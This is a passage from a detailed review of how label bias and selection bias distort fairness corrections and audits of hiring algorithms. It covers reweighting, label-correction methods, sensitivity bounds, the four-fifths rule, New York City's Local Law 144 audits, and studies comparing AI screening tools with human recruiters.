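If we treat the shares in the 100-person dataset as exact, two assumptions cannot both hold. One is that men and women deserved equal base rates, and the other is that recruiters' errors depended only on a person's sex and deserved label. Under the second assumption, recruiters cannot have overlooked deserving men, because every man with a doctorate got a callback, and they cannot have given men undeserved callbacks, because no man with only a bachelor's degree got one. The men's deserved base rate must therefore be the recorded 71%. By the same reasoning, recruiters gave women no undeserved callbacks. They called at least two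 thirds of the deserving women, because two thirds of the women with doctorates got a callback. So at most 27% ÷ 2/3, or 41%, of the women deserved a callback, which is far below the men's 71%.

Every number in the table for the 180-person dataset is compatible with men and women sharing a base rate anywhere from one third to two thirds. If the rate was one third, recruiters could have called back every deserving person, plus 20 undeserving men and 10 undeserving women. If it was two thirds, they could have called back nobody undeserving and overlooked 10 deserving men and 20 deserving women.

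Other combinations of assumptions are possible too:

| Account of the data | 100 people | 180 people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, then label bias | Ruled out | Possible |
| Equal chances for people with the same degree, then label bias | Possible | Ruled out |
| Equal base rates, then selection bias | Possible | Possible |
| Equal chances for people with the same degree, then selection bias | Ruled out | Ruled out |
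| No bias, and the groups really differ | Possible | Possible |

Favier and colleagues prove that equal base rates followed by selection bias can explain any dataset. The explanation in the last row, that the recruiters were right, is also always possible. Three explanations therefore remain for each dataset, and the right correction depends on which one is true.

### Giving some examples more weight

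Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate but had a bias. More exactly, of all the ways to label people that favour a group by a given amount, the recorded labels are the ones closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. When fairness means equal selection rates, it follows that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. To undo it,

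deserved odds = k × recorded odds,

and a developer can achieve this by giving the group's positive examples k times the weight of its negative ones. Nobody knows k, so the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, increase the weight of its positive examples and reduce the weight of its negative ones.
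4. Retrain, and repeat.

The method changes no labels. Jiang and Nachum see this as a legal advantage, because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

In the invented pool with three kinds of résumé, recruiters called 60% of group B's strong applicants and 47% of its middling ones, while 90% and 70% deserved a call. If we leave group A alone and increase k until both groups have an average score of 30%, k is about 3, and group B's scores become 82% for strong résumés and 73% for middling ones. These scores are much closer to the deserved rates but not exact, because the recruiters missed a fixed share of deserving applicants, which changes the odds by a different factor for each kind of résumé. Favier and colleagues derived a constant factor for selection bias, so the right weights depend on how the bias arose.

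The larger risk is that the algorithm adjusts the weights until the selection rates are equal, which is right only if the groups deserve equal rates. If group B really had only 200 deserving applicants and recruiters had found them all, the records would be the same, so the algorithm would compute the same k and inflate the group's scores.

Jiang and Nachum's benchmark results can't show whether this happens, because most of the test labels may have the same bias as the training labels. On a dataset of American communities and their crime rates, for instance, reweighting reduced the gap measure from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 12% to 30%. Some of the additional errors may have been correct predictions that were counted as wrong because the test labels were biased.

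They also ran a test with known labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A classifier trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate on correctly labelled test images. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on the correct labels. But they had set the algorithm's target share of twos at 10%, the share that should be twos. An employer would need the equivalent figure, the share of each group that deserves a callback.

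### Requiring equal true positive rates

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and restrict which classifiers the algorithm may choose. *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that requiring equal true positive rates on the biased labels can lead the algorithm to the classifier that is best on the true labels. The proof assumes that this classifier selects the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in each, with errors spread at random. It also assumes that recruiters judge the advantaged group correctly and overlook a random share of the deserving people in the other group.

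The best classifier passes the equal-rates requirement because, as explained earlier, random oversights leave its true positive rate unchanged. It must also make fewer recorded mistakes than any other classifier that passes. The pool with three kinds of résumé, which does not meet all the theorem's conditions, still shows why this can happen:

| Whom the classifier selects | Recorded true positive rates, A and B | Recorded mistakes | Mistakes on deserved labels |
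|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and middling in A, only strong in B | 100% and 30% | 280 | 320 |
| Strong and middling in both | 100% and 100% | 300 | 200 |
| Only strong in both | 30% and 30% | 400 | 440 |
| Nobody | 0% and 0% | 500 | 600 |

Without the requirement, an algorithm would choose the classifier in the top row, which has the fewest recorded mistakes. The requirement excludes that classifier. The algorithm could still reject group B's middling applicants, but only if it also rejected group A's, which would add many recorded mistakes because group A's labels are accurate. It therefore selects the middling applicants in both groups, and true mistakes fall from 320 to 200.

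This depends on group A being large enough. If group B had more than six times as many applicants as group A, rejecting the middling applicants in both groups would give the lower recorded error. Under the theorem, any label bias short of total can be corrected if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the data and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

The requirement does harm if the groups really do differ. Suppose the recruiters were right that only 60% of group B's strong applicants and 47% of its middling ones deserved a callback. Mistakes measured against the recorded labels are then real mistakes, and the requirement raises them from 280 to 300. The requirement also can't correct label errors that follow a pattern in the applications, because a classifier that copies those errors already has equal true positive rates.

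*Recovering from Biased Data* compares requiring equal true positive rates with a simple form of reweighting that matches the groups' recorded base rates. Reweighting works when the data have either label bias or missing people, but can fail when they have both. Suppose 300 of 1,200 potential applicants in group B deserve a callback. All 300 apply, but only 300 of the other 900 do, and recruiters overlook half of the applicants who deserve a callback. The records show 150 callbacks among 600 applicants, or 25%. If group A's recorded rate is also 25%, reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the deserving applicants in group B have the wrong label. Requiring equal true positive rates can still lead to the best classifier.

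The paper also says that requiring equal selection rates fails under label bias, which seems to be a mistake when nobody is missing from the data. By assumption, the best classifier selects the same share of both groups, and changing labels does not affect whom it selects. In the table above, requiring equal selection rates would lead to the same choice as requiring equal true positive rates.

### Searching for the wrong labels

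Several recent methods try to identify individual labels that are wrong. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) scores every label by how much it needs correcting. The score is higher if a classifier is unsure about the case, if the label differs from those of the ten most similar cases, and if changing it would bring the groups' base rates closer together. Disagreement with similar cases has the most weight. The method then changes labels until each group's base rate is within 5% of the overall rate, so the assumption that base rates should be similar determines how many labels change.

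The researchers tested the new method on a million bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They reversed some labels for applicants aged 50 and over, corrected the data with the method, then trained a classifier and tested it on clean labels. With 20% of the labels reversed, the classifier had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.752 for an earlier correction method. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the earlier method's figure is an average over 50 random settings.

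The test also met the method's main assumption by design. Before adding errors, the researchers shuffled applicants' ages so that age had no relation to fraud. This gave the groups equal true base rates, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when those rates differ. In hiring, comparing neighbours can also miss consistent bias. If recruiters rejected everyone in a group who had a gap in their work history, the wrong labels would match one another and look correct.

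Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) used them to look for labels with an unusually large effect. In MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the method found nearly 90% of the wrong labels after 20% of the labels in one class were reversed. In a set of chest X-rays, wrongly labelled images consistently had higher influence scores. Images of digits are rarely ambiguous, so a wrong label stands out, but callbacks are much harder to predict. The random forest in the age experiment ranked applicants only slightly better than chance, and a wrong refusal would hardly stand out among thousands of similar refusals that were right.

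*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) has a developer specify the chance that a label is wrongly lowered or wrongly raised in each group, rather than trying to identify individual errors. During training, a neural network predicts the deserved label, a short program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and the algorithm compares that prediction with the data. After training, the developer removes the program and keeps the network.

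The method is flexible, and its assumptions are easy to inspect, but the results depend on the numbers the developer supplies. For the middling applicants in group B, recruiters' records show a 47% callback rate:

| Share of deserving applicants the developer thinks recruiters called | Corrected chance for a middling résumé | Decision at a cut-off of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | Reject |
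| 80% | 58% | Select |
| 67% | 70% | Select |

All three versions fit the records equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore warn against having the algorithm learn the error rates and the classifier together, because the problem then has no unique best answer.

### Restricting what the classifier can see

Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, leave the labels as they are and limit the information in the applications. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's, each by up to 2.5 points on average. They trained models on the altered scores and admitted the top 20%.

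A standard model, which converted the text of each application into about a thousand numbers, learned the bias thoroughly. At the highest level it admitted almost no women. Several common remedies also had problems:

- **Removing words that reveal gender** left enough clues for another model to guess gender with an AUC of 0.81.
- **Making the data independent of gender** forces equal selection rates, which penalises the better-qualified group if the groups differ. The researchers rejected this option on theoretical grounds and did not test it.
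- **Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each application** lowered women's scores too much. Even with unaltered scores, the standard model favoured female versions, apparently because gender stood in for relevant qualifications that the model had not captured. Averaging removed that advantage without supplying the missing information.

The researchers instead worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of recommendations. A language model scored every application on each measure. Models trained on these measures showed almost no gender bias, and admitted the most women and the best-qualified classes at every level of added bias. They were less accurate than the standard model on the altered scores but more accurate on the original ones.

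This approach does not assume that the groups are equally qualified, which is an advantage over most of the others. It does assume that the list contains everything relevant and that the bias does not work through items on it. If women do more public service and evaluators undervalue their applications, a model may learn to give public service too little weight. The experiment's conditions suited both assumptions, because the added bias depended only on gender and staff from the programme that produced the "correct" scores had helped to write the list.

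### How many wrong labels would change the verdict?

If no assumption about the labels is convincing, an auditor can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives bounds for several fairness measures when some positive cases are labeled negative.

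For the false positive rate, take one group with N recorded negatives, F of whom the classifier selected. Suppose that h of the N are overlooked people who deserved a callback, and that the classifier selected h₁ of these. Removing the overlooked people from both counts gives

true false positive rate = (F − h₁) / (N − h).

Nobody knows h₁. If the classifier selected all the overlooked people, h₁ equals h, and if it selected none, h₁ is zero. As long as h is no larger than either F or N − F, the true rate therefore lies between

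(F − h) / (N − h) and F / (N − h).

A hypothetical employer has 2,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Recruiters called 600 applicants in group A, and the classifier selected 140 of the 1,400 they didn't call, a false positive rate of 10%. In group B, recruiters called 400, and the classifier selected 240 of the 1,600 they didn't call, a rate of 15%. The classifier seems to apply a lower standard to group B, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. We assume that group A's labels are correct.

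| Overlooked people in group B | Lowest possible false positive rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| 89 | 9.99% | 15.9% |
| 200 | 2.9% | 17.1% |

Setting the lower bound equal to 10% gives h = (240 − 160) / 0.9, or 88.9, so the verdict could reverse if recruiters overlooked 89 deserving people in group B. That would be 18% of the group's 489 deserving people, which is about the size of the callback penalty for applicants around 50 in the large age experiment. A reversal would therefore not require an extreme amount of discrimination.

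The bounds are wide because they allow for any pattern of errors. If recruiters overlooked people at random, the classifier should select those people at the same rate as the people recruiters called. Suppose it selected 75% of the people in group B who received callbacks (300 of 400). The verdict would then reverse if recruiters had overlooked 124 people. If they had overlooked 200, the true rate would be 6.4%, whereas the bounds allow anything from 2.9% to 17.1%.

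Fogliato and colleagues developed these methods for criminal justice, where the recorded label is a new arrest and the true label is a new offence. In COMPAS, the Florida reoffending data, Black defendants had a higher recorded false positive rate than white defendants, which some people attribute to a difference in reoffending rates. Fogliato and colleagues considered what would follow if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. In that case, 12% of white defendants would have reoffended without being arrested, and for most ways those reoffenders could be distributed among white defendants, the gaps in error rates would be larger than recorded.

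Small errors could also change the result of a calibration test, which checks whether people with the same score have the same risk. COMPAS passed the test for race, but it would have failed if 20 white defendants with one particular score had reoffended without being detected. In data from Pennsylvania, a score that the researchers built clearly failed the test, but the failure could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

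#### When people are missing as well

Two biases can together change a verdict that neither would change alone. In the employer example, accounting for 50 overlooked people could lower group B's false positive rate to no less than 12.3%, which would not change the verdict. Suppose the labels are correct but 400 undeserving people in group B never applied. If the classifier would have rejected them all, the rate in the full population would be 240 / 2,000, or 12%, which would not change the verdict either. With both problems, the rate could be as low as 190 / 1,950, or 9.7%, and the verdict could reverse.

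*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of calculation. An auditor draws a diagram of how the variables affect one another, sets a limit on each bias and adds any other assumptions. A program then searches for the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with these inputs.

Besides label and selection bias, they consider how an organisation's own decisions can change the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest makes its members more likely to default, and the defaults then seem to justify refusing them loans. An employer could do something similar by training some new staff better than others and then using performance reviews as labels.

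The researchers examined standard datasets from fairness research and judged that every one had at least one of the three problems and about 60% had all three. They then tested common fairness measures with three kinds of classifier. Realistic amounts of bias often made the bounds too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the most robust measure. Measures that compare how well the people selected from each group turn out were the most fragile. But even demographic parity depends on which population the auditor considers. If women avoid a company because of its past discrimination, its treatment of the few who apply may look fair.

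### Data with a biased label and a better one

An auditor can narrow the possibilities most directly by getting a better label for some of the same people. In the employer example, a panel that could not see applicants' groups might review a random 300 of the 1,600 refusals in group B. If the panel judged that 38 of them deserved a callback, the estimate for all the refusals would be about 200, with a 95% interval from roughly 140 to 260. The whole interval is above the 89 needed to put the verdict in doubt. The auditor could also check how many of the 38 the classifier had selected, which would replace the wide bounds with an estimate. These estimates depend on the panel being less biased than the recruiters, and an anonymised résumé may still reveal a person's group.

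Adriaensen and colleagues use the same idea to set the error rates in their method, estimating them from a small part of the data that has both labels. They report that this reduced bias in real tabular data and in images.

Few public datasets have two labels for the same people. One is the student dataset described earlier, which Lenders and Calders created by adding people's predictions to existing school records. The records include sex and parents' education, so a tester can check for bias on either.

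Defrance and colleagues used this dataset to compare ten fairness methods, including some that change labels, some that alter the training process and one that sets a separate cut-off for each group. They found that fairness and accuracy improved together on the students' actual results, which supports the case for correcting biased labels. The finding does not show that any particular correction would work in hiring, because recruiters may make different errors from people guessing school results.

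The dataset is too small to compare ten methods precisely, especially in small groups. Defrance and colleagues therefore also used five sets of American census records, each covering 600,000 to 3.2 million people, but these have only one label per person.

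## What audits of deployed hiring systems measure

Few employers have a second, better set of labels, and the law does not require them to find one. Official audits of hiring tools mostly compare selection rates, which can be distorted by selection bias but not by label bias.

### The four-fifths rule

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is using a procedure that disadvantages one group whatever the employer intended. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, issued guidelines with a rule of thumb for disparate impact. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. If the ratio is below four fifths, or 0.8, the employer may have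 to justify the procedure.

A low ratio does not by itself make an employer liable. As Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, the employer can argue that the procedure is valid, meaning its results are related to how well people would do the job, and that the business needs it. The employer can still lose if the applicant identifies an alternative that would affect the group less and cost little more.

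A correlation between applicants' scores and a later outcome, such as sales, is one accepted kind of evidence that a hiring tool is valid. But if the outcome label is a manager's rating and managers underrate one group, a tool with the same bias will match the ratings well and look valid.

The rule's future is uncertain because a 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) states that the order's effect on federal policy was not yet clear.

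Bommasani and colleagues treat the EEOC's guidance as two conditions. The impact ratio must be below 0.8, and the gap must be too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The table applies both conditions to two groups in an example that New York City published for auditors. The comparison group is white men, of whom the tool selected 215 out of 412.

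| Group | Selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 0.79 | 0.9 |

Neither group meets both conditions. The gap for Black men is probably not due to chance, but their ratio is just above 0.8. The women's ratio is below 0.8, but with 17 applicants, chance could easily explain it. If the tool had selected one fewer Black man, their ratio would have been 0.797, and the employer might have had to defend the tool.

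### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor computes each group's selection rate. If it scores candidates, the auditor computes each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

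The scoring rate can miss a gap among the top applicants, who are most likely to get an interview. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same median, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if an employer interviewed only people who scored at least 1.5 points above the median, it would interview 6.7% of group A and 3.0% of group B.

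The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use, which may come from one employer or several. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The published summary must then explain where the test data came from, but the rule sets no standard for how closely the data must resemble real applicants.

Several things remain outside the audit:

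- **Other protected characteristics.** The audit does not cover age or disability, so a penalty like the one in the large age experiment would never appear in it.
- **People whose sex or race is unknown.** The auditor only has to report how many there were. In the city's example there were 250.
- **Very small groups.** The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
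- **The quality of the choices.** Nothing in the calculation depends on who deserved to be selected.

The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the law's audit requirement, although applicants can still sue under other laws.

The selection rate does not always measure the tool alone. The city's definition includes an example in which 40 of 100 Hispanic women are "selected for an interview after use of" the tool. If a recruiter made the selections after seeing the tool's advice, the rate measures the recruiter and the tool together. The rate could therefore be the same whether the recruiter corrected a biased tool or followed a fair one.

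### Which employers publish an audit

The city's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, students searched the websites of 391 employers. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises the study, 267 had open jobs covered by the law, and the researchers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants.

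A missing report does not prove a violation, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have concluded that the law does not cover it. An outsider can't tell which. Most of the reports the researchers found showed no problem under the EEOC's rule of thumb. But these reports are a convenience sample, because an employer with a poor ratio has the strongest reason to decide that its tool is not covered.

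In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

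Enforcement may be getting stricter. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it won't change what they measure.

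### Where each bias can enter

The next table compares the two selection-rate tests with two tests that use labels.

| Test | Can label bias distort it? | Can selection bias distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | No | Yes, through who applied |
| New York City audit | No | Yes, through who applied, whose employers shared data and whose sex or race is known |
| Validity evidence from job ratings | Yes | Yes, because only people who were hired have ratings |
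| Equalized odds on past callbacks | Yes | Yes |

A selection-rate test doesn't use labels in its calculation, but biased labels may well have shaped the tool being audited. The test can reveal the effect of those labels, unless the pattern of who applied hides it.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and providers must check the data for possible biases. The requirement that data be representative concerns selection bias, and a provider can check it if it knows who ought to be in the data. The requirement that data be free of errors could cover label bias, but a provider can't find the wrong labels from records that show only what recruiters decided.

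Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date when these duties take effect. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months for hiring systems.

American courts have yet to decide how far the makers of hiring software are liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss bias claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). That ruling lets the case continue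 but does not decide whether the software discriminated. A New York City audit would examine race but not Mobley's other two grounds, age and disability.

### Four million applications from one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play a set of online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company had no power to edit or veto the research.

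For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and 58% of applicants did in the average position. The rest were unlikely to get further.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. All the impact ratios were at least 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately because the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs.

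| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions that met both conditions for adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had selected the group at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

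These figures include a correction for running hundreds of tests, which limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions met the conditions for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

Pooling can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, like the gender gaps at the companies that Kline, Rose and Walters studied. It can also create a gap where no position has one. In this invented example, both jobs treat the two groups equally:

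| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job that selects 60% of applicants | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Job that selects 20% of applicants | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 |
| Both jobs | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The pooled impact ratio is 0.54 only because most of group B applied for the job that is harder to get. New York City's worked example pools records from several employers in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

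The sample is so large that the pooled rates have almost no sampling noise. Black applicants sent about 155,000 of the applications, so the standard error of their selection rate is about 0.13 percentage points. The sample is therefore strong evidence that this vendor's recommendations differed by race, and that the differences were much larger in some positions than in the pooled figures.

It is much weaker evidence about hiring software in general, because all the applications, however many there are, come from one vendor. That vendor uses games instead of résumés and was unusually willing to share its records. Vendors that refuse may have different results, possibly worse ones.

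About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, so the comparison may leave out some employers entirely. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions, which seems right, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants with a recorded race scored differently from the rest.

The data also cannot show whether the lower rates were deserved, because the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. The classifiers learned from current employees, whom the employers had already chosen. If those choices were biased, the classifiers could have learned to prefer people who played like the favoured group. The vendor tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it, and an earlier study of seven models supported its account. Gaps still appeared,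 possibly because the people the vendor tested the models on differed from those who later applied.

The records also track the same person across employers, which audit studies and single-company studies can't do. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than expected if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to the employers sharing one vendor. They compared these results with the fictitious applications of Kline, Rose and Walters, where rejections across employers looked independent.

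That comparison is less informative than it seems, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weaker applicants would get more rejections even from employers with nothing in common. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the selection rates.

### A CV sorter tested on invented CVs

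An auditor who distrusts recruiters' decisions can create applications with known correct labels. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritize, Don't Decide* to audit a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs. The audit was not independent, because Mohammadi and Sparla work for AcademicTransfer, the Dutch job platform that supported the study. But they report several faults in their tests.

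A language model wrote 300 CVs for a real assistant professor vacancy, 75 at each of four quality levels defined by a rubric based on the vacancy's six requirements. Each CV's correct label was the level the model had been told to write for. No human judged the CVs, so recruiters' prejudices could not affect the labels.

The tool came close to the best possible result, but in a test where CV length alone also identified the best candidates. A committee following the tool's order would find 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the pile, compared with 95% of the pile in an arbitrary order and 47.5% in the best possible order. The researchers later discovered that the language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest CV at the top level had 5,263 characters and the longest at any other level had 5,243, so sorting by length put all 75 of the best candidates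 first.

They generated a new set of CVs, each limited to 700 to 800 words. The tool's main result still held, but the new CVs had another shortcut. Counting mentions of the conferences and journals named in the vacancy now sorted them almost perfectly, partly because the rubric counted publications. The labels were free of recruiters' bias but easier to predict than a real committee's judgement would be.

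The artificial mix of candidates also affected the results. Half of the CVs were relevant, which is far more than many vacancies attract. With that mix, a committee would have to read 1.06 times as much as with a perfect ranking. When the researchers reduced the relevant share to 10%, this rose to 1.63 times.

This answer key could show whether the tool found good CVs, but not how it would treat real groups of applicants, because the CVs did not come from such groups. Changing the names moved scores by only about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. The tool learns each committee's preferences from the CVs its members label. In the test, an operator entered the rubric's labels, but in real use a committee that undervalued one group could teach the tool to rank that group's CVs lower. The tool deletes what it has learned at the end of each session, so the bias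 would not pass to the next committee. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the committees to monitor impact ratios.

### When recruiters and software disagree

Another way to audit a tool is to have people assess the same applicants. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. They received 3,296 applications and randomly assigned most applicants to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same answers.

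Only 1,019 applicants had both scores, mainly because many dropped out. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, while 85% of a control group, who only had to click a link, confirmed their interest. Men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to finish the recorded interview. The scores therefore describe applicants who were willing to complete a recorded interview, and the women among them may have been more strongly selected than the men.

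The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with zero as the average for each type of evaluator. "Minority applicants" are mainly Black and Hispanic people, and the other group is mostly white and Asian.

| | AI tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.145 | −0.070 |
| Men | −0.105 | 0.043 |
| Women's average minus men's | 0.250 | −0.113 |
| Minority applicants | 0.122 | −0.097 |
| Other applicants | −0.068 | 0.043 |
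| Minority average minus others' | 0.190 | −0.140 |

The tool favoured women and minority applicants, while the recruiters favoured men and non-minority applicants. The recruiters' gender gap was smaller than the tool's and not quite statistically significant.

It is tempting to conclude that the recruiters were biased and the tool corrected them. But each evaluator's gap has two parts:

measured gap = deserved gap + evaluator's bias.

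Subtracting one evaluator's gap from the other's removes the deserved gap and leaves the difference between their biases, which is about 0.36 standard deviations for gender. Many pairs of biases produce that difference. In the next table, a positive bias favours women.

| Deserved gap between women and men | AI tool's bias | Recruiters' bias |
|---|---|---|
| Women 0.25 higher | 0 | −0.36 |
| No gap | +0.25 | −0.11 |
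| Women 0.11 lower | +0.36 | 0 |

In an audit study, researchers make the groups equal by design, so they could rule out most rows. But these applicants were real, and nobody knows what scores the women and men deserved. If the two groups deserved equal scores, the recruiters came closer to that than the tool did.

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates without accounting for who the better candidates were. Men were 59% of the candidates with scores, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the tool's. If we pool the three jobs, women's impact ratio on the recruiters' shortlist is about 0.85, and men's ratio on the tool's shortlist is about 0.64. The rule would therefore flag the tool for its effect on men and pass the recruiters.

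The tool read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The recruiters may have reacted to an accent or to someone's appearance, or noticed clear speech that a transcript doesn't capture. The tool's judgements also depended on human ones, because its makers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The disagreement may therefore be partly between those experts and the four recruiters in the study.

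Avery and colleagues checked the candidates' LinkedIn profiles a year later for outside evidence. Candidates who scored one standard deviation higher on the tool were 7 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. With both scores in the same model, the figures were about 7 points and 1 point, but the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level. The tool's scores explained 2% of the variation in who found a new job.

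This is some evidence that the tool ranked individuals better. It does not show which evaluator treated women correctly, because a tool could rank people well within each sex and still add the same bonus to every woman's score. Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted outcomes about equally well for men and women, but such a bonus would not affect that result. A more direct test would check whether men and women with the same score did equally well afterwards. Even then, the outcome depends on other employers, who may discriminate or use the same tool.

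### The case for counting selections

Selection-rate audits have weaknesses, but the alternatives in these studies needed invented CVs, a year of follow-up or a team of professional recruiters. An impact ratio needs only how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. An auditor can compute it for every position an employer fills and compare the results between tools and between years.

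A tool also cannot get a good ratio just by agreeing with biased recruiters. The classifier that copied the recruiters in the invented pool passed the equalized odds test but would fail the four-fifths rule. A low ratio is a good reason to look for better evidence, such as an independent review of rejected applications, even though it does not prove discrimination.

Published ratios also give outsiders something to examine. Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments in April 2019. They found that only three mentioned the four-fifths rule, and they found little information on whether the assessments worked.

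Measuring each position separately would make these audits more informative but less precise. If a tool selects half of a large comparison group, the gap for a group of only 30 applicants is statistically significant only when the impact ratio is about 0.64 or lower. An employer with many vacancies that each attract few applicants could therefore have a real problem in several of them that no single test detects. Combining the results of the separate comparisons, instead of merging the applicants into one pool, would recover some of the lost precision when the gaps are in the same direction.

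## Testing language-model screeners with altered résumés

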